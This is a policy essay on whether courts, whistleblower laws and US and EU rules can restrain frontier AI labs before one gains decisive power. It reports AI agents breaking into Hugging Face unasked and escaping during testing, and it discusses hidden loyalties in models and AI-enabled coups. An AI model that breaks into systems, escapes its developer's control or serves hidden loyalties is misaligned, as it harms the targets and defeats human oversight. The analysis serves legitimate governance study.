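The disclosure is good evidence for those who trust the present arrangements. Two competitors told the government before they told the public, which gave officials time to act. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. It also told them to find and remove several older methods, including some that many websites use. Anthropic had already published such work when the stakes were lower. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's Mythos model had helped discover, neither of which affected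 any system in use.

But both companies had reasons to disclose the discovery. They rely on the same encryption as everyone else and are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. A company that wanted decisive power would have reason to keep quiet, because the ability to read other people's secrets is most useful when nobody knows about it. Under the same law, it could have kept the discovery to itself, at least until it used the method to break into something.

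The episode also left officials relying on the companies to interpret the companies' own discoveries. In the joint statement published by the NSA, the three offices wrote that they had reached their assessment of the threat "in consultation with these technology companies". Consulting the companies is sensible, since they know the work best, but the public has less information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the NSA, in a separate notice on the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the joint statement found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if the danger is serious but not yet practical, but outside cryptographers can't check this without the name of an algorithm.

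Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies reported "promptly," because the companies have not said when they made the discoveries. They could have waited a day or two months. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident, but no law sets a deadline for reporting a dangerous new ability.

### What employees may disclose

If a company stays silent, officials may still hear from an employee, who can describe an unreleased model before it has harmed anyone. No victim or outside investigator can do that. Whether employees speak up depends partly on what the company can lawfully do to them in response.

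California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell the government or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects some staff who report a danger even if it breaks no law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

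SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An ordinary engineer who told officials about a lawful but alarming model would have a much weaker claim to protection. Federal law also protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Building a model capable of overpowering the government isn't in itself illegal, so the engineer could be taking a serious risk by disclosing it.

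These laws don't protect employees who go to the press or to a private research group. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who studied the Defense Production Act's application to AI, told Nolan's readers that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. That view has some merit, because secrets about how a lab trains or guards its models would be valuable to foreign spies, and a private group may protect them badly. But private groups also do much of the testing that officials rely on.

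### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni became public on October 1. The company said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It called their conduct a breach of trust and denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. A spokesperson also alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The company did not say which policies the three had broken.

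The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8, and each explained the decision differently. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He was the company's technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had support from board members and executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

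Wang said OpenAI told her she had lost her job for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press about new model designs that are harder to monitor.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on October 29 about what they called the firing of apparent whistleblowers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes reports that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. People who discuss security problems have ordinary reasons not to leave messages on a phone, so the disappearing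 messages might not mean that the researchers were hiding something.

No outside review has tested either account. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it can't reveal without disclosing the information it was trying to protect, but its silence about the policies makes that hard to judge. The researchers' explanations are detailed but give only their side. Based on what is public, the researchers probably don't qualify for legal protection even if everything they say is true, because the disclosures at issue went to private groups.

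The dismissals could still leave officials less informed. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. Someone deciding whether to call the attorney general may not check which disclosures are protected, but will notice that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs.

Casar's letter also gives a more specific reason to be cautious about relying on companies' answers. It cites press reports that two OpenAI employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's August 31 reply to an earlier letter from Casar did not mention those warnings. Casar could not force a fuller answer, because members of Congress generally need a committee's authority to issue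 a subpoena.

### Who would read the reports?

Reports help only if officials can understand them and notice what is missing. The Commerce testing centre that examined Fable's safeguards has the most relevant expertise in the civilian government, but Congress has given it little money. In the 2024 budget, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Britain's AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year in 2025, though Britain's AI industry is much smaller.

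The centre has had access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Congressional Research Service notes that those early agreements did not include every leading developer or require public reports on the tests. Executive Order 14409 gave the main role in testing to the NSA, which has far more experts in hacking and cryptography than the centre. The NSA's budget and staff numbers are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people it has assigned to AI.

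Trump also gave work to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. It began 2025 with about 3,300 employees and lost roughly a third of them that year. The order told the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists but provided no new money. The Treasury, which leads the software clearinghouse, had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. California's reports go to an office that spends most of its time on wildfires, earthquakes and floods.

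Outside evaluators can fill some of the gap, as METR did after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI decided how much METR and Redwood Research could see, and gave them six days. Critics complained that the evaluators had too little time and access. Anthropic said in September that it would let groups such as METR verify its safety practices. A company that invites an evaluator can also withdraw the invitation, and the evaluator can't force it to share what it leaves out.

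Even a well-funded agency with a right to every report would learn only what the company had noticed. In late October OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on records of the Hugging Face incident, and the system flagged the danger in entries from more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had no such system running in July and noticed the break-in only after it was over, so officials would have learned of it too late to prevent it, even under a rule requiring immediate reports.

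## Would enforcement come too late?

Courts and officials can punish a company only while they can overpower it. Today they can overpower any AI company, so a late penalty still hurts. The argument that existing law already makes AI companies answer to elected government is weaker if a company could gain decisive power before anyone could win a case against it. A contested case usually takes between six months and ten years, and AI research is getting faster.

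### How long the law takes

| Legal action | What the clock measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Export letter to Anthropic | Delivery to the deadline for complying | About 90 minutes |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Ultimatum to deadline | 3 days |
| Anthropic's first request to block a designation | Lawsuit to temporary order | 17 days |
| California's case against OpenAI | Break-in to lawsuit | 128 days, with no trial yet |
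| Section 3252 designation | Lawsuit to ruling | 171 days |
| Section 4713 designation | Lawsuit to ruling | 200 days |
| Review of OpenAI's restructuring | Start of review to agreement | Just over a year |
| Prosecution of Stewart Rhodes | Attack on the Capitol to conviction | Almost 23 months |
| Google search case | Lawsuit to remedy | Almost 5 years, with appeals pending |
| AT&T case | Lawsuit to break-up | Just over 9 years |

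Only the executive branch acted within days, and it did so by skipping the steps that slow everyone else down. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave Anthropic no hearing before his export letter took effect. The dispute over the designations, in which judges had to hear both sides, took about six months. The D.C. Circuit agreed in April that Anthropic needed a speedy final decision, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and issued one 170 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. That deadline passed three weeks before the court ruled on whether the exclusion was lawful.

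Anthropic brought both cases, so they show how quickly courts can restrain the government rather than a lab. But a lab fighting a government lawsuit would have the same rights to file evidence, argue and appeal, and would have good reason to use them all if it expected to be much stronger in a year.

Courts can move sooner in an emergency, as Judge Lin did when she temporarily blocked one designation. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, sometimes before hearing from the other side. If officials knew what a lab was about to do and could name the law it would break, they might stop it almost immediately. Long delays arise when the parties dispute the facts or the meaning of the statute, as they have in nearly every case about advanced AI so far.

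These times all exclude the period before officials learn that anything is wrong. OpenAI's agents were reportedly probing Hugging Face in May, two months before the break-in and six months before California sued. The times also exclude how long Congress takes to fill a gap in the law. Congress passed the 1938 drug law within a year of the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. But members first introduced a remote access bill in April 2024, and the Senate had not voted on the latest version by July 2026.

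### How far AI moves in that time

Anthropic estimated that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. The courts needed about the same six months to rule on the Pentagon's designations.

According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work Anthropic measured and was not fully autonomous in any of it. About 30,000 AI agents were active on Anthropic's main research platform at any one time in August. Anthropic screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion that month. That comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions, or roughly one every two minutes, whereas California has spent months investigating a single break-in.

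Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI can finish. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that in March 2024 Anthropic's best model could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that this length has since doubled roughly every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that about two years later, a preview version of Mythos managed tasks of at least 16 hours, which is about 240 times as long. The government needed almost four years just to get from filing the Google search case to a finding that Google had broken the law.

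Neither measure shows how fast the models themselves are improving. After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the stronger part of the case.

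Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much more researchers would have to produce for the pace of AI progress to double. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, researchers' output has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times, as if every researcher had ten days for each actual day. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

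At ten times normal speed, researchers would do nearly five years of work during the 171 days that one designation case lasted. That figure overstates the problem for the courts, because progress depends on more than research labour. At the doubled pace METR estimates, a lab would make as much progress during that case as it used to make in a little under a year. During a case as long as Google's, it would make about ten years' worth. Those estimates are too low if the acceleration compounds, as Cotra thinks it may, and too high if it fades.

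Outside review also came late. On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this disagreement 16 weeks after July 15, even though METR had unusually good access.

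Lawyers and judges use AI too, and it could shorten the months they spend on documents. But a defendant needs time to answer, and a human judge still has to decide. Elections are even harder to speed up because, as Anthropic itself has pointed out, AI can't make them come sooner than a constitution allows.

### When a penalty deters

A slow legal system can still control a company that fears the eventual consequences. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when that fear is enough. He compared liability, under which victims sue after an accident, with regulation, which sets safety requirements beforehand, and identified four factors that determine which works better.

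Two of them favour liability for AI. A lab usually understands its own models better than officials do, and liability lets the lab choose its own precautions. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts get involved only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones.

The other two favour regulation. A company may escape a lawsuit because the harm appears years later or nobody can trace it to the company, or it may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell analysed companies that can't pay in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For example, a hypothetical company with $500 billion in assets has no more to lose from a $5 trillion disaster than from a $500 billion one, so it has too little reason to spend on preventing the larger one.

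Shavell concluded that activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, which governments tend to regulate heavily, usually have features that make liability inadequate. Advanced AI may have these features in an extreme form. No company could compensate a country for a coup. Shavell's wrongdoers may escape liability because they are bankrupt or hard to find, but a company that had taken over the government would not face a lawsuit because it could block any attempt to enforce the law against it.

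The arithmetic of deterrence is simple. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

**size of the penalty × chance of paying it > gain from breaking the law**

Suppose a lab could gain $10 billion by secretly breaking a safety law, and a court would fine it $40 billion if the case succeeded. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The fine deters the lab as long as the lab's chance of having to pay it is above 25%. Delay weakens the deterrent, because if the lab can earn 15% a year on its money, it needs only about $20 billion today to cover a $40 billion fine in five years.

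| The invented lab's position | Chance of paying | Expected fine, paid at once | Expected fine in today's money, paid after five years | Does the fine deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary large company | 60% | $24 billion | $12 billion | Yes |
| Officials rely on its models and hesitate to sue | 30% | $12 billion | $6 billion | Only if courts act quickly |
| It can disrupt an investigation | 5% | $2 billion | $1 billion | No |
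| Courts can no longer reach it | 0% | Nothing | Nothing | No |

A court could make up for a lower chance that the lab pays by imposing a larger fine, but only to a point. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion, and at zero no fine is large enough. Actual penalties are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so even a lab that was certain to pay would profit from any violation worth more than that.

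Unlike ordinary lawbreakers, people who try to seize power escape punishment if they succeed. They face a penalty only if they fail and a court then convicts them. Assume, again with invented figures, that courts convict nine in ten of those who fail. If the plot has a 1% chance of success, a penalty worth about 1% of the prize is enough to make it a bad bet. At a 50% chance, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the prize, at 90% ten times as large, and at 99% about 110 times. The penalty can't keep rising to match, because courts can't impose anything worse than death or life in prison.

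The calculation leaves out much of what makes the law a deterrent. Companies act through people, and most people would not take even a 5% risk of life in prison to make their employer richer. Many also obey the law because they think they should. But these facts matter less the more the plan depends on a few determined people rather than ordinary employees.

### Why anyone obeys a court

Courts have no army, so they rely on marshals, banks, police officers and the public to act on their orders. The Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this cooperation part of the definition of law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He rejected John Austin's older theory that law is whatever a sovereign commands and backs with threats, because a gunman also gives orders backed by threats, and nobody has a duty to obey him.

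Hart argued that a legal system exists only while two conditions hold. People must generally obey its rules, for whatever reason. Officials must also accept, as a standard for their own conduct, the rules that settle what counts as law and who may change or apply it. A judge who ignores a valid statute is making a mistake by the judge's own standards, and other officials will treat it as one. A legal system therefore ends once its officials stop applying its rules, even though it can survive many other people breaking them.

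Hart also thought law depends on people being roughly equal in strength. Nobody is strong enough to dominate everyone else for long without help, since even the strongest person has to sleep. That makes it worthwhile for everyone to accept common rules, and it lets the majority who obey them punish the few who don't. Hart noted that countries are much less equal than individuals, which is one reason international law lacks dependable sanctions. A company with decisive power would create the same kind of inequality within a single country.

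### Three kinds of company

Every leading lab in December 2026 depends on other people for staff, chips, electricity and banking. If a lab defied a court, its bank would freeze its accounts when a judge ordered it to, because the bank's managers would not want to be in contempt themselves. Its power company and cloud suppliers would be in the same position, and many of its engineers would resign or talk to prosecutors. These people could disagree with the court and would still comply if they expected everyone else to obey it, which is how Hart's first condition sustains itself. A court order against such a company would therefore be effective, probably within days.

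If a company can disable or corrupt the people who enforce the law, a court could still issue an order against it, but those people might be unable or unwilling to carry it out. In the worst case, the company attacks the government's own systems. In a milder case, which is already imaginable, agencies depend so heavily on one company's AI that they hesitate to act against it. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, even though it had other suppliers. Officials who put off enforcement because they can't do without a company might never notice when they stopped accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct.

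Whether an order would be enforced would then depend on how many enforcers the company had failed to corrupt. The United States has 50 state governments, thousands of separate police forces and a judiciary that doesn't answer to the president, so corrupting all of them would be extremely difficult. But the company might only need to delay or confuse the few bodies able to act against it until its position was secure.

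A company that no longer needs human staff loses the people who might refuse an order, resign in protest or testify. A threat to jail employees has little force when there are hardly any, and jailing the chief executive would not necessarily stop AI agents already at work. But the company still needs electricity and hardware, and it still has a bank account. If officials are honest and capable, they can enforce an order against it by cutting off all three.

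The danger is greatest when a company can corrupt the police and doesn't need employees. If it relied on thousands of employees, it would risk one of them exposing the corruption, and police who did their job could still stop a lab with no employees. A lab that faced neither obstacle could ignore the courts long before it was strong enough to conquer anyone.

### The argument that a company could get there

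The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a stricter standard in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. He argued that whether one project could gain such a lead depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, the leader will probably finish before its nearest rival has started. If it takes decades, rivals will copy the leader's methods and governments will have time to respond. If it takes months or years, either outcome is possible.

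Courts would have no role in the fastest of these scenarios, because even an emergency order requires a judge, an application and someone who knows what to ask for. In the slowest scenario, antitrust law might be fast enough. METR's evidence best fits the middle scenario, where the outcome depends partly on how early officials start and whether they need a contested ruling before they can act.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, applies a similar argument to a country's own government. It starts from the fact that people who seize power have always needed help from many others. In March 1920, for instance, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, chancellor. Senior officials wouldn't take his orders, the central bank wouldn't pay out money on his signature, and a general strike stopped the trains and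 cut off the electricity. Kapp fled after four days.

AI could remove that protection by doing the work of the people who refused. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them rather than to the law. Someone inside an AI project could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the government then relies on. Or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself and use them to gain power until nobody could stop it. A lab's executives could do the last two without breaking into anything, because they would be misusing systems their own company built.

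This argument is about what could happen, and no company has come close to doing it. It also applies to governments. The openly loyal soldiers in the first scenario would most likely serve a president or a general, so handing a lab's models to the state would not remove the danger. The argument bears more narrowly on the reply from existing law. Court orders depend on cooperation, and the argument gives a reason to think AI could make that cooperation unnecessary.

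### Reasons to expect the law to hold

AI models run in data centres. The largest use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a company can't easily hide or move one. Marshals can enforce a warrant there without understanding the model, and a power company can disconnect the site in minutes. A lab could copy its weights elsewhere beforehand, but the copy would be of little use without a great deal of computing power.

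Seizure is the most convincing answer to the claim that enforcement must come too late, because it doesn't require a long trial first, though someone still has to decide in time. The leading labs use data centres in several states and countries, often renting space from cloud companies that also serve hospitals and banks, so cutting off one lab completely could do a lot of damage to the cloud companies' other customers. A judge would want evidence before allowing that. If the lab had so far only built a very capable model, prosecutors might have no crime to cite in their application.

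The state also has armed forces, a nuclear arsenal and AI of its own. American defence and intelligence agencies use models from several labs, and if one company attempted a coup, its rivals would have strong reasons to help the government resist. AI may strengthen the police and the courts as much as it strengthens any one company.

How much this helps depends on the gap between the models the government has and the best model in the lab. Agencies mostly use models that companies have chosen to supply. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that makes itself better), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone could be consistent with a rate of progress that has hardly changed since before Mythos, and that the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. An agency that judged a lab by its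 products would underestimate it. The government also buys its AI from the companies it might one day have to resist, so the hidden loyalties that Davidson and colleagues describe are worrying. Buying from several suppliers reduces that risk, because a hidden loyalty in one company's models would not affect the others'.

Law also has most of its effect before anyone goes to court. Lawyers vet contracts, accountants refuse to sign false statements, and engineers ask whether a project is legal. Hart thought a theory of law based only on punishment missed the many people who treat a rule as a reason to act, whether or not anyone is watching. Anthropic obeyed the June export order without a marshal having to enforce it. A coup would need long preparation, giving lawyers, suppliers and board members many chances to object.

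This protection weakens as AI takes over the staff's work, unless the AI also refuses to take part in crimes. Developers already train models to refuse many illegal requests, and a model that reliably refused to help its own company's executives break the law would provide some of the protection that a conscientious employee does. But those executives decide how to train the model, so outsiders would need a way to check the training. OpenAI's agents broke into another company without being asked, so it would be unwise to assume that models will obey the law better than the people they replace.

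Finally, perhaps no company will ever get far enough ahead for any of this to matter. If several labs stay level, a court has time to act. The leading labs hire from each other, buy similar chips and release comparable models within months. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the same kind of internet encryption while testing unreleased models, which suggests that neither was far ahead in that field. Progress could also slow as better methods become harder to find or labs run short of computing power for experiments. METR saw no obvious bottleneck of this kind at Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

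A lead can also go unused. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, but it didn't try to use that monopoly to dominate the world. Bostrom discusses whether it could have. He suggests that some of the things that restrain human organisations, such as fear of a gamble and disagreement among the people who would have to carry it out, might restrain an AI system less. An executive whose AI did all the work would also need the cooperation of fewer people than President Truman would have needed.

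## Would rules that apply in advance close the gap?

Courts may be too slow to restrain a company once it is powerful, so the law could require permission before anyone builds or uses the most capable models. No American law does this for AI. The European Union can already inspect advanced models and keep them off its market, but its law largely exempts what a company does before release. Several American proposals from 2026 would give officials power over a company's internal work, but Congress has passed none of them.

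### Why existing American law falls short

In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, asked whether existing American statutes could add up to a system of advance control. Its memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, surveys every power that might plausibly help and concludes that the short answer is "no". Such a system would require officials to track and license chips and the creation of advanced models, and to license the distribution of those models.

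Congress wrote each of these powers for some other purpose, so each covers only part of the problem. Agencies could put safety conditions in federal contracts, but a company could decline them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act applies only to transactions that involve a foreign party. The Federal Trade Commission could sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and has made companies delete models they built with illegally collected data, but it must proceed case by case. A section of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president, in an emergency, close or seize devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids. This description might cover the computers in a data centre, but no president has ever used the power.

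The memorandum also argues that a president should almost never create a licensing system for a transformative technology without Congress. Stretching an old statute to create one would put a company under officials' control without giving legislators a say in the terms.

The events of 2026 change part of this answer. In a June letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law to impose a temporary licence requirement on two models, which the memorandum had treated as possible only in theory. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and start with approved organisations, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The Federal Trade Commission, which had shown little interest in AI safety in 2024, has since opened an investigation of two labs. The government therefore has more practical control over releases than the memorandum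 expected. It knows less about how companies create models, because Trump revoked the reporting duty that the memorandum counted as a form of tracking. No official is known to have used an existing statute to stop a training run, and the answer is still no for work that a company keeps to itself.

### Permission to own a reactor

American nuclear law is an example of a full system of permission. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly over fissile material and the plants that produced it. Congress rewrote the Act in 1954 to let private companies build and run reactors, but only under a federal licence. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs a permit before it starts construction and a licence before it operates the reactor, and at both steps it has to show that the plant will be safe. Government inspectors then work at the site, and the regulator can suspend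 the licence.

Because possession itself requires a licence, officials don't have to show that the owner means harm or that an accident is close. They can also enforce the requirement through the companies that supply the fuel, which need licences too. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the fuel is the advanced chip, which is why the memorandum's ideal system starts with hardware.

Nuclear licensing is slow, however. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia and received its licence in February 2012. A review of that length would be useless for a model that its developer replaces within months. Congress also set the nuclear licensing conditions in 1954 as it opened a government monopoly to private companies, which had little to lose from them. With AI, it would be imposing conditions on companies that already have the technology, investors and lobbyists.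 Anyone with access to model weights can also copy them, which is not true of uranium.

The Atomic Energy Act itself is unlikely to help. A capable model might work out secret facts about bomb design from public sources, and the memorandum discusses whether the Energy Department could therefore require permits for such models. It describes such a requirement as unlikely, partly because companies could challenge it under the First Amendment.

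### What Europe can already do

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including one based in California. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request or obstructing an evaluation (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

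This law gives officials much stronger powers to learn about AI models than anything in the United States. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them demand source code, model weights and the same access as a company's own employees. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal how they are testing the model. Before August, officials could only ask for access, and the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June.

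The law also lets the Commission act quickly. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission fines it, but in an urgent case the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission needs only initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

Developers of the most advanced models must address a broad set of dangers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among them. The company in Amodei's example, which indoctrinates its customers, could therefore violate European law even though its conduct may be legal in the United States.

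The research exemption is the main gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as the legal site SpringLex (2024) reproduces it, leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The Act's preamble adds that a developer's duties should not apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes, as long as the model isn't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are unaffected. Legislators wanted to protect laboratories from paperwork. But a lab that used an unreleased model to speed up its own research, and so moved towards decisive power, could argue that the exemption covered this work.

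The Commission may soon test this argument. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn about the summer's break-ins, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Some lawyers replied that both companies' agents had escaped during testing, which the exemption covers. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk. That reading seems reasonable if the models were already on sale in Europe, because the exemption ends when a company puts a model on the market, but it is harder to defend for an unreleased model.

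As of December 6, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. It might open one that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

European enforcement has limits even where the law clearly applies. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. A lab could also leave the European market and keep working in the United States. The AI Act shows that a public authority can bind these companies in advance, but American voters have no say over the Commission, so the Act doesn't make the companies answer to elected government at home.

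### The bill before Congress

The main American bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It was still in committee in September and will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that grow with a company's size. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it releases the model, and must tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A company that has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI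 spending over that period, must admit independent, government-licensed verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary.

The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. No current American law clearly gives an official that power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new findings. The company could demand a fast hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate defiance would be a crime.

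The bill would also restrain officials. Any federal official could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under the bill. It would have required Lutnick to give written reasons for the June order, state the conditions for lifting it, and normally let Anthropic try to fix the problem first.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers less than its emergency power suggests. It defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage. It improves on that law by covering a model that helps build a cyber weapon, even with a human in charge. The act could therefore cover an executive who planned to attack the government's computers with an obedient model, but probably not one who planned a bloodless takeover through persuasion or dependence. The risk must also be present or impending. A lab with a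 model strong enough to overpower the government, but no evident plan to use it, might present no imminent risk, whereas nuclear law would require a licence in the equivalent case.

The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with less computing power, officials would need Congress to lower the threshold. Even if the bill became law immediately, companies would have at least a year to produce their safety frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* adds that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out.

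### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

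The two bills differ most over who decides. Anthropic's bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal court for an order, and the judge would rule "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the judge would have to weigh the harm a ban would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use.

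After what happened to Fable, Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved. A judge would also protect its competitors from an official with a grudge. Courts can act within a day in an emergency, so the requirement need not make the rules unworkable. But officials would have to prove a technical case to a judge with no technical training, possibly about a model they had only just heard of, while the company's experts argued against them.

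The draft is also weaker on knowledge. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but need no licence, and the department could not set standards for their work. The labs could pay them, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would override state laws such as California's SB 53. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim credits it with better provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research, though. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state law, which it called "not precise enough".

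### A waiting period and a ceiling

In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei went further than his company's draft. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposes that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

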